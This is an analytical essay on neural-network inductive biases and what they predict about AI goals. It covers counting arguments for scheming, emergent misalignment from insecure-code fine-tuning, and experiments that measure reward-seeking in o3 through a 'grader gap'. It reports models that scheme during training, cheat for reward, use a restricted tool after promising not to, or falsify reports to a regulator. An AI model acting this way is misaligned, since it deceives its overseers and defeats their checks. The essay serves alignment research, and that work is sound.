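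In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to compute the carry from the columns to the right before it writes their digits. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount carried into the hundreds column, before rounding, is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the first digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. The model seems to make a noisy, continuous estimate of this amount and then round it down. Its mistakes cluster where the amount is close to a whole number, because a small error there changes the carry.

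*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of how language models do arithmetic an open question. All these studies used fairly small models that had to answer without writing out any steps, so they don't show how reliably a leading model adds when it can show its working or run code.

### What the failures count against

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a network has to produce its prediction in a fixed number of layers. In Vafa's data, a planet orbiting a Sun-like star at 0.3 times the Earth-Sun distance completes three orbits in the six months between observations. Calculating its path from forces would take many small steps, each depending on the one before, but the transformer had only twelve layers. Treating the orbit as an ellipse lets it skip most of those steps. Finzi and colleagues found the same trade-off with cellular automata.

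Training may also stop too early. Anyone who tested Nanda's network soon after it memorized its training pairs would have concluded that it hadn't learned to add. More training doesn't always help, though. Shaw and colleagues wrote a short solution to parity by hand, but their optimizer didn't find it.

In other cases a network can predict its training data well without learning the full rule. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of Othello, a board game, then fine-tuned them to output the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right next moves, which were what they had been trained to predict. Something similar may be true of arithmetic. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on multiplication develops an explicit carry when a space comes before each digit of the answer. It suggests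 that large language models haven't developed one because their training data never required it.

Even so, networks don't generally learn the function with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. By that measure, exact addition is far simpler than addition with scattered errors, because listing the errors takes extra bits. A learner that minimized Kolmogorov complexity would have learned exact addition after seeing a modest number of correct sums, but GPT-J hadn't done so by the end of its training.

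The same results don't rule out a bias towards rules that a particular architecture can express briefly and run quickly enough. By that standard, several partial rules may be simpler for a transformer than one exact procedure. But the claim is circular unless someone measures in advance which rules are simpler for the architecture, as the researchers did with coloured digits and watermarks.

The failure in one of Vafa's smaller experiments is harder to excuse than the failure on orbits. A marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line with five positions, and a network reads the list of moves and predicts the next one. The short rule for finding the marker's position is to count the moves to the right and subtract the moves to the left. A transformer has enough layers to do this, since a single layer of attention can tally the moves. Knowing the position also helps predict the next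 move, because the marker can't move left from the first position or right from the last.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the trained transformer on 100 examples in which each position had a random yes-or-no label, then checked whether it gave the same answer for different lists of moves that end at the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48, compared with 0.27 without the original training. An LSTM scored 0.78.

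The transformer seems to have only partly learned a short, fast and useful rule, though the choice of labels could also explain the result. If a network stores the marker's position as a single number, a pattern such as yes, no, yes, no, yes needs four thresholds, like the complicated features that Shah's networks ignored. A network that counts perfectly could therefore still get a low score.

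## What each account predicts about the goals and habits of large AI systems

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the training data could not determine which one the agent would follow later.

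Large language models go through a similar kind of training, called reinforcement learning (RL), after they have learned to predict text. A grader, which can be another model or a program that checks answers, scores the model's outputs, and the optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Many different goals would lead to the same scores, so any forecast of what the finished model will do in new situations has to be based on its inductive bias.

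*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a pattern that favours certain actions. A reward-seeking motivation, for example, favours actions that the AI predicts will lead to high reward. A goal in this sense describes only how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, and there may be nothing inside the network that looks like a goal.

### The argument that scheming is likely

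A scheming model has a goal its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue that goal later. For instance, it might expect that bad behaviour would lead the developers to change its weights. A scheming model and a model that shares its developers' goal could therefore behave identically during training.

*counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a common argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then we should expect an X. Almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or collecting prime numbers, could give a model a reason to behave well in training, but only a few goals are ones the developers wanted. So most of the goals that fit the training record seem to belong to schemers, models that behave well in training to serve some other goal.

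The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a more detailed case in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Hubinger thinks nobody understands the inductive biases of machine learning well, and so considers two scenarios. With low path dependence, training produces roughly the same kind of model whatever route it takes. With high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which the model learns things.

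In the low path dependence scenario, Hubinger assumes that training favours some mix of short and fast programs, and that a capable model has already learned what its training rewards. The model's weights could encode the developers' goal directly, but that goal is complicated and takes many bits. They could instead encode a pointer, which is an instruction to look up what the developers want and do it. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including one that takes very few bits, and work out good behaviour from what it has learned about training. A preference for short programs might therefore favour the schemer, but a preference for fast programs disfavours it, because it has to do extra reasoning before it behaves well.

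In the high path dependence scenario, the model first learns rough goals that correlate with reward, such as collecting gold coins in the current game. Later it learns how its training works. Extending the goal to "gold coins in all future games" may take only a small change to the weights, and the model then has a reason to do well at everything the grader scores. Making the model pursue what its developers want could take a larger change. Hubinger concludes that scheming is likely in both scenarios.

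In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, all the goals that fit the training record are about equally likely. The "hazy" version is only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight until someone finds a reason to rule it out. Carlsmith relied mainly on the hazy version and estimated that goal-directed models capable of scheming would have about a 25% chance of doing so if developers trained them with ordinary methods.

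### Would the same counting rule out generalization?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which argues that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalize. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, a trained network should do no better than chance on new inputs. Networks do much better, so Belrose and Pope conclude that this way of counting is invalid for goals too. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at 0.1% or less, about 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure.

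Some people object that networks generalize because researchers spent decades looking for methods that make them generalize. Nobody has yet done the same for methods that prevent scheming, so the success of today's networks might not be very reassuring. This objection has some merit. The random-label experiment showed that standard networks generalize without regularization, but people had already chosen those architectures because they worked, as Teney and colleagues suggest for ReLU and residual connections. Researchers could choose them by measuring errors on held-out data. A schemer would do well on held-out tests, so the same trial and error wouldn't remove it.

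Still, the reply defeats the strict version of the argument. If a uniform count over functions gives the wrong answer for photographs and arithmetic, we have no reason to trust a uniform count over goals.

### Weighing programs instead of counting functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead, because far more programs compute a simple function than a complicated one. Suppose we run every 100-bit string as a program. If a function needs only 30 bits, the other 70 can be anything, so 2^70 strings compute it. If a function needs 60 bits, only 2^40 strings compute it, about a billion times fewer. This is the 2^(−K) weighting from Solomonoff's method, and it predicts generalization whenever the true rule is short.

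What does this weighting predict about goals? Let A be the number of bits it takes to make a model pursue the intended goal. Let S be the number it takes to add the scheming machinery, which amounts to "find out what training rewards, and do that for as long as it serves goal g". Stating g takes some further bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible goals but halves the weight of each one. If no goal's code word is the beginning of another's, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, so

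weight of all schemers ≤ 2^(−S)

weight of the intended goal = 2^(−A)

and the odds of getting a schemer are at most 2^(A − S) to 1. If A is 50 and S is 40, that is about a thousand to one in favour of scheming. If A is 30 and S is 40, it is at least a thousand to one against.

The huge number of possible goals now barely affects the calculation. It helps the schemer only because any goal will do, so the program needs no extra length to specify a particular one. Weighing programs therefore answers the objection about generalization, but it doesn't show that scheming is likely. That depends on the difference between two lengths, and nobody has measured either.

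### How much shorter could a schemer be?

Hubinger expects A to be large because human wishes are complicated. But a schemer also needs a representation of what the developers want, or it couldn't imitate a model with the intended goal. Since both models contain this representation, the model with the intended goal could just refer to it. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits. A and S may therefore differ by only a few tens of bits, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

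The importance of a few tens of bits depends on how training works. If a learner draws programs with probability 2^(−K), a 20-bit difference in K changes the odds by a factor of about a million. But a network with a trillion weights that absorbs about 2 bits per weight can hold 20 bits in ten weights, and the order in which it learns things could easily matter more than such a small difference. SGD acted much like random sampling on networks with 128 possible inputs, but tests of the volume hypothesis found clear differences between the two. Nobody has run such a test on anything like a language model.

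A very small difference in performance would also outweigh the schemer's assumed 20-bit advantage. The formula that predicted when networks would switch from colour to shape multiplies a rule's excess loss by the number of examples. Suppose the schemer's extra reasoning takes up capacity and makes its predictions worse by a billionth of a bit per token. Over a trillion tokens, this adds 1,000 bits to the description, 50 times the advantage. The simplicity argument works only if the two models' performance is almost identical throughout training.

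So the strict counting argument fails, and its replacement depends on A and S, which nobody knows. Something like Carlsmith's hazy version still holds, since not knowing A and S is no reason to put the probability of scheming near zero. But that version doesn't support a probability near 100%.

### When a narrow bad habit spreads

Experiments on simpler cases can at least show which of two rules a language model learns when both fit the data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the model stayed well behaved on the unrelated questions.

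Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". Experts surveyed before they knew the result failed to predict it, which suggests that intuition alone is a poor way to forecast what models learn.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, while about 99% of answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

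A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether the narrower rule was impossible to learn or just harder by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. With this penalty, the model did learn the narrower rule, giving bad medical advice but behaving normally elsewhere.

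They could then compare the two solutions as changes to the same model:

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | How low the training loss gets for a change of a given size | The general solution reaches a lower loss |
| Stability | How much the loss rises when noise disturbs the solution | The general solution loses less |
| Influence on ordinary text | How much the change alters the model's predictions on pretraining data | The general solution alters them more |

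Efficiency can explain why ordinary training reaches the general solution. Fine-tuning starts from the unmodified model and changes it in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. If the general direction lowers the loss more per unit of change, the change in that direction grows first, much as the component of strength 4 grew before the component of strength 1 in the two-layer linear network. Once the model gives bad medical advice with high probability, little loss is left for the narrow direction to reduce.

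The influence on ordinary text suggests that the difference comes from pretraining, which seems to have given the model a direction for general badness that already affects many of its predictions. Pushing along that direction is easy, while the narrow rule also needs a condition that switches it off outside medicine. "Give bad advice" is therefore the shorter rule relative to what the model already knows.

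This fits the compression account, but it also fits the optimizer and data accounts. The general direction probably comes from the pretraining data, where texts by and about people who behave badly in many ways at once are common. The researchers also took these measurements after they knew which rule models learn. In a stricter test, researchers would measure the efficiency of both rules for a new dataset and publish a prediction before training without the penalty.

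### Models that follow the grader

An RL model may also learn to do whatever it thinks its grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls this a natural hypothesis because reward-seeking is a simple goal that doesn't involve unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Unlike a schemer, a reward-seeker doesn't have to reason that high scores now will help it with something else later, so any pressure for short or fast computation should favour the reward-seeker.

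Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a reward-seeker and a helpful model act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers fine-tuned a model on made-up news articles, papers and textbooks that described what graders reward. Changing only this belief would have left the result ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) might write more of them because it assumes users like them too, or because the documents mentioned them.

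They therefore set the grader against a rival authority. One copy of the model read that the grader wants list comprehensions and the user wants ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂

where rate₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions instead of loops, and rate₂ is how often the second copy does. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the user has a negative gap.

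Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. Gaps between other authorities (the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation) stayed small and changed less. So the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to every authority in the documents.

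The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The early version behaved much the same whether the documents described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing the task, but the late version behaved very differently. Given a prompt that asked for a random odd number but contained a stray note about a grader rewarding even ones, a late version answered 4.

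The measure gives sensible results on models whose habits the researchers already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had picked up a weaker tendency to cheat showed a much smaller change. The researchers had also trained three other models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and each sided with its intended authority on short Python tasks.

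This is good evidence that RL can make a model more sensitive to what it believes the grader wants. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect another goal. The trend also comes from only one run. Since the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already had a 33-point gap, a positive gap doesn't by itself mean that a model has learned to cheat.

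The architecture stayed the same throughout the o3 run, so a fixed prior over functions can't explain on its own why sensitivity to the grader grew. Something in the training must have favoured it.

### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be the score of a prompt and its output on some trait, such as agreeing with the user. Let T be the average of s, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that prompt and output. The change in the trait is then

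ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive when the outputs that become more likely tend to have the trait. The second term measures changes in the score itself. It is zero for traits that one can judge from the text alone, because a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones agree with a hint from the user. Overall, 40% of answers agree with the hint. A training step then makes every right answer 10% likelier and every wrong answer 10% less likely, which raises overall agreement to 0.5 × 1.1 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.9 × 20% = 42%. The 2-point increase equals the covariance, 0.02, between agreement and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. Agreement rose even though the grader checked only whether answers were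 right.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. They trained separate copies with suggestions that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the copies whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

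In one sense, training did reward the habit of following suggestions. With four options, guessing is right 25% of the time. If the suggestion is right 75% of the time, a model that always follows it gets three times as much reward as one that guesses. Following the suggestion is a shortcut, like recognizing the duck by the water behind it, and a small model that is bad at arithmetic has little to gain by ignoring the suggestion.

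The equation is also less predictive than the close match suggests. It holds by definition for any change in probabilities, so the match mostly confirms that the sampling was accurate. One can calculate ω only by comparing the model before and after the step. A forecast needs a theory of what ω will be. The simplest one is that each output's probability changes in proportion to how far its reward R is above average, with step size η:

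ω ≈ 1 + η(R − average R)

ΔT ≈ η Cov(R, s)

This would be enough if training could adjust the probability of each output separately. But a network's outputs share weights, so a step that makes one output more likely also changes the probability of others that the model never produced in training. In emergent misalignment, for example, training that made bad medical advice more likely also made hostile answers about unrelated subjects more likely. The architecture, the optimizer and earlier training all affect which outputs change together, but the Price equation takes this pattern as given.

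### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues published in December. Researchers can use it to describe and measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Variety in the training tasks might be one of these pressures. *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

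A small calculation, separate from that model, shows how this could happen. Suppose there are N training environments. Each has its own trick that earns the reward only there, and one general strategy earns it everywhere. In each environment, the model initially uses the trick with probability q and the general strategy with probability g, both small. In the simplest form of RL, a rare strategy's probability p grows at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p arises because the model has to try a strategy before it can earn a reward for it, and the other because an update of a given size changes a probability in proportion to its current value.

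The general strategy gets practice at every step, while each trick gets practice in only one step out of N. In suitable units of time,

1/p(t) = 1/g − t for the general strategy

1/p(t) = q⁻¹ − t/N for each trick

A strategy takes over when the right-hand side gets close to zero, which happens at t = 1/g for the general strategy and at t = N/q for the tricks. The general strategy wins if N is larger than q/g. These are the times when q is 1 in 100 and g is 1 in 10,000:

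| Environments | Tricks take over at | General strategy takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With ten environments, the tricks solve everything by time 1,000. By then the general strategy has grown only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000, and it stops growing because there is no more reward to gain. Each of the last two columns applies only if the other kind of strategy hasn't already won. With 1,000 environments and the same total training, say 20,000 units, the general strategy wins easily.

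If the general strategy starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many environments, so the boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* found a roughly straight line in its toy model of reward-seeking. The results also suggest that enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

This argument doesn't apply only to reward-seeking, because "do what the user asks, carefully" may also work in every environment. If that strategy starts at 1 in 100, it takes over at time 100 in the calculation, long before a reward-seeking strategy that starts at 1 in 10,000. Reward-seeking gains an advantage mainly where the grader makes mistakes, because a model that follows those mistakes scores higher than one that does the task properly. More varied training with a more accurate grader could favour good habits for the same reason.

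The outcome in this calculation depends heavily on how common each strategy is before RL starts. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect and emphasizes the properties a model has after pretraining and early fine-tuning. Brown and Young (2026) studied the influence of earlier training directly in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 new environments, and found that salient features strongly influence the agents' behavior there. If the right-hand wall is more salient to an agent than the coin, the agent is more likely to head for the wall.

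### What would count for or against each account

The five accounts make different predictions about goals and habits, but experiments so far rarely distinguish between them. Emergent misalignment fits at least three of the accounts, and the o3 experiment varied only the amount of training. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to change one ingredient at a time, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, but measure a habit such as the grader gap instead of loss on benchmark questions.

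| Account | What it predicts about goals and habits | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Models with the same training text, tasks and grader end up with the same habits | Changing only the architecture or optimizer reliably changes the grader gap | Giving a legitimate reason for insecure code prevented the general bad behaviour. More accurate hints made the models of Soubki and colleagues follow wrong ones. Neither experiment compared architectures |
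| Architecture | Among goals that fit the training record, the likeliest are those that the most settings of the weights produce | Random weights that fit the record rarely give the goal that trained models learn | Only small classifiers and similar networks, where random weights often did worse than trained ones. There is no direct evidence about goals |
| Optimizer | The habit that lowers the loss or raises the reward fastest early on wins, so the order of training matters | Habits stay the same when researchers change the optimizer or the order of tasks | General misalignment lowers the loss more for a change of a given size. Brown and Young studied task sequences, but with agents much simpler than large language models |
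| Compression | When two goals do equally well in training, the model learns the one with the shorter description, given what it already knows | Models learn the longer rule even though researchers measured both lengths beforehand and performance was equal | The formula worked for coloured digits. Emergent misalignment fits, but nobody predicted it from description lengths. The lengths of A and S for scheming are unknown |
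| Computation | Models learn goals and rules that they can apply quickly, so partial rules and reward-seeking should be more common than scheming | Schemers are as common as reward-seekers even when extra reasoning lowers the reward | Networks used shortcuts for orbits and arithmetic. Højmark and colleagues found growing sensitivity to the grader, but their measure doesn't separate reward-seekers from schemers |
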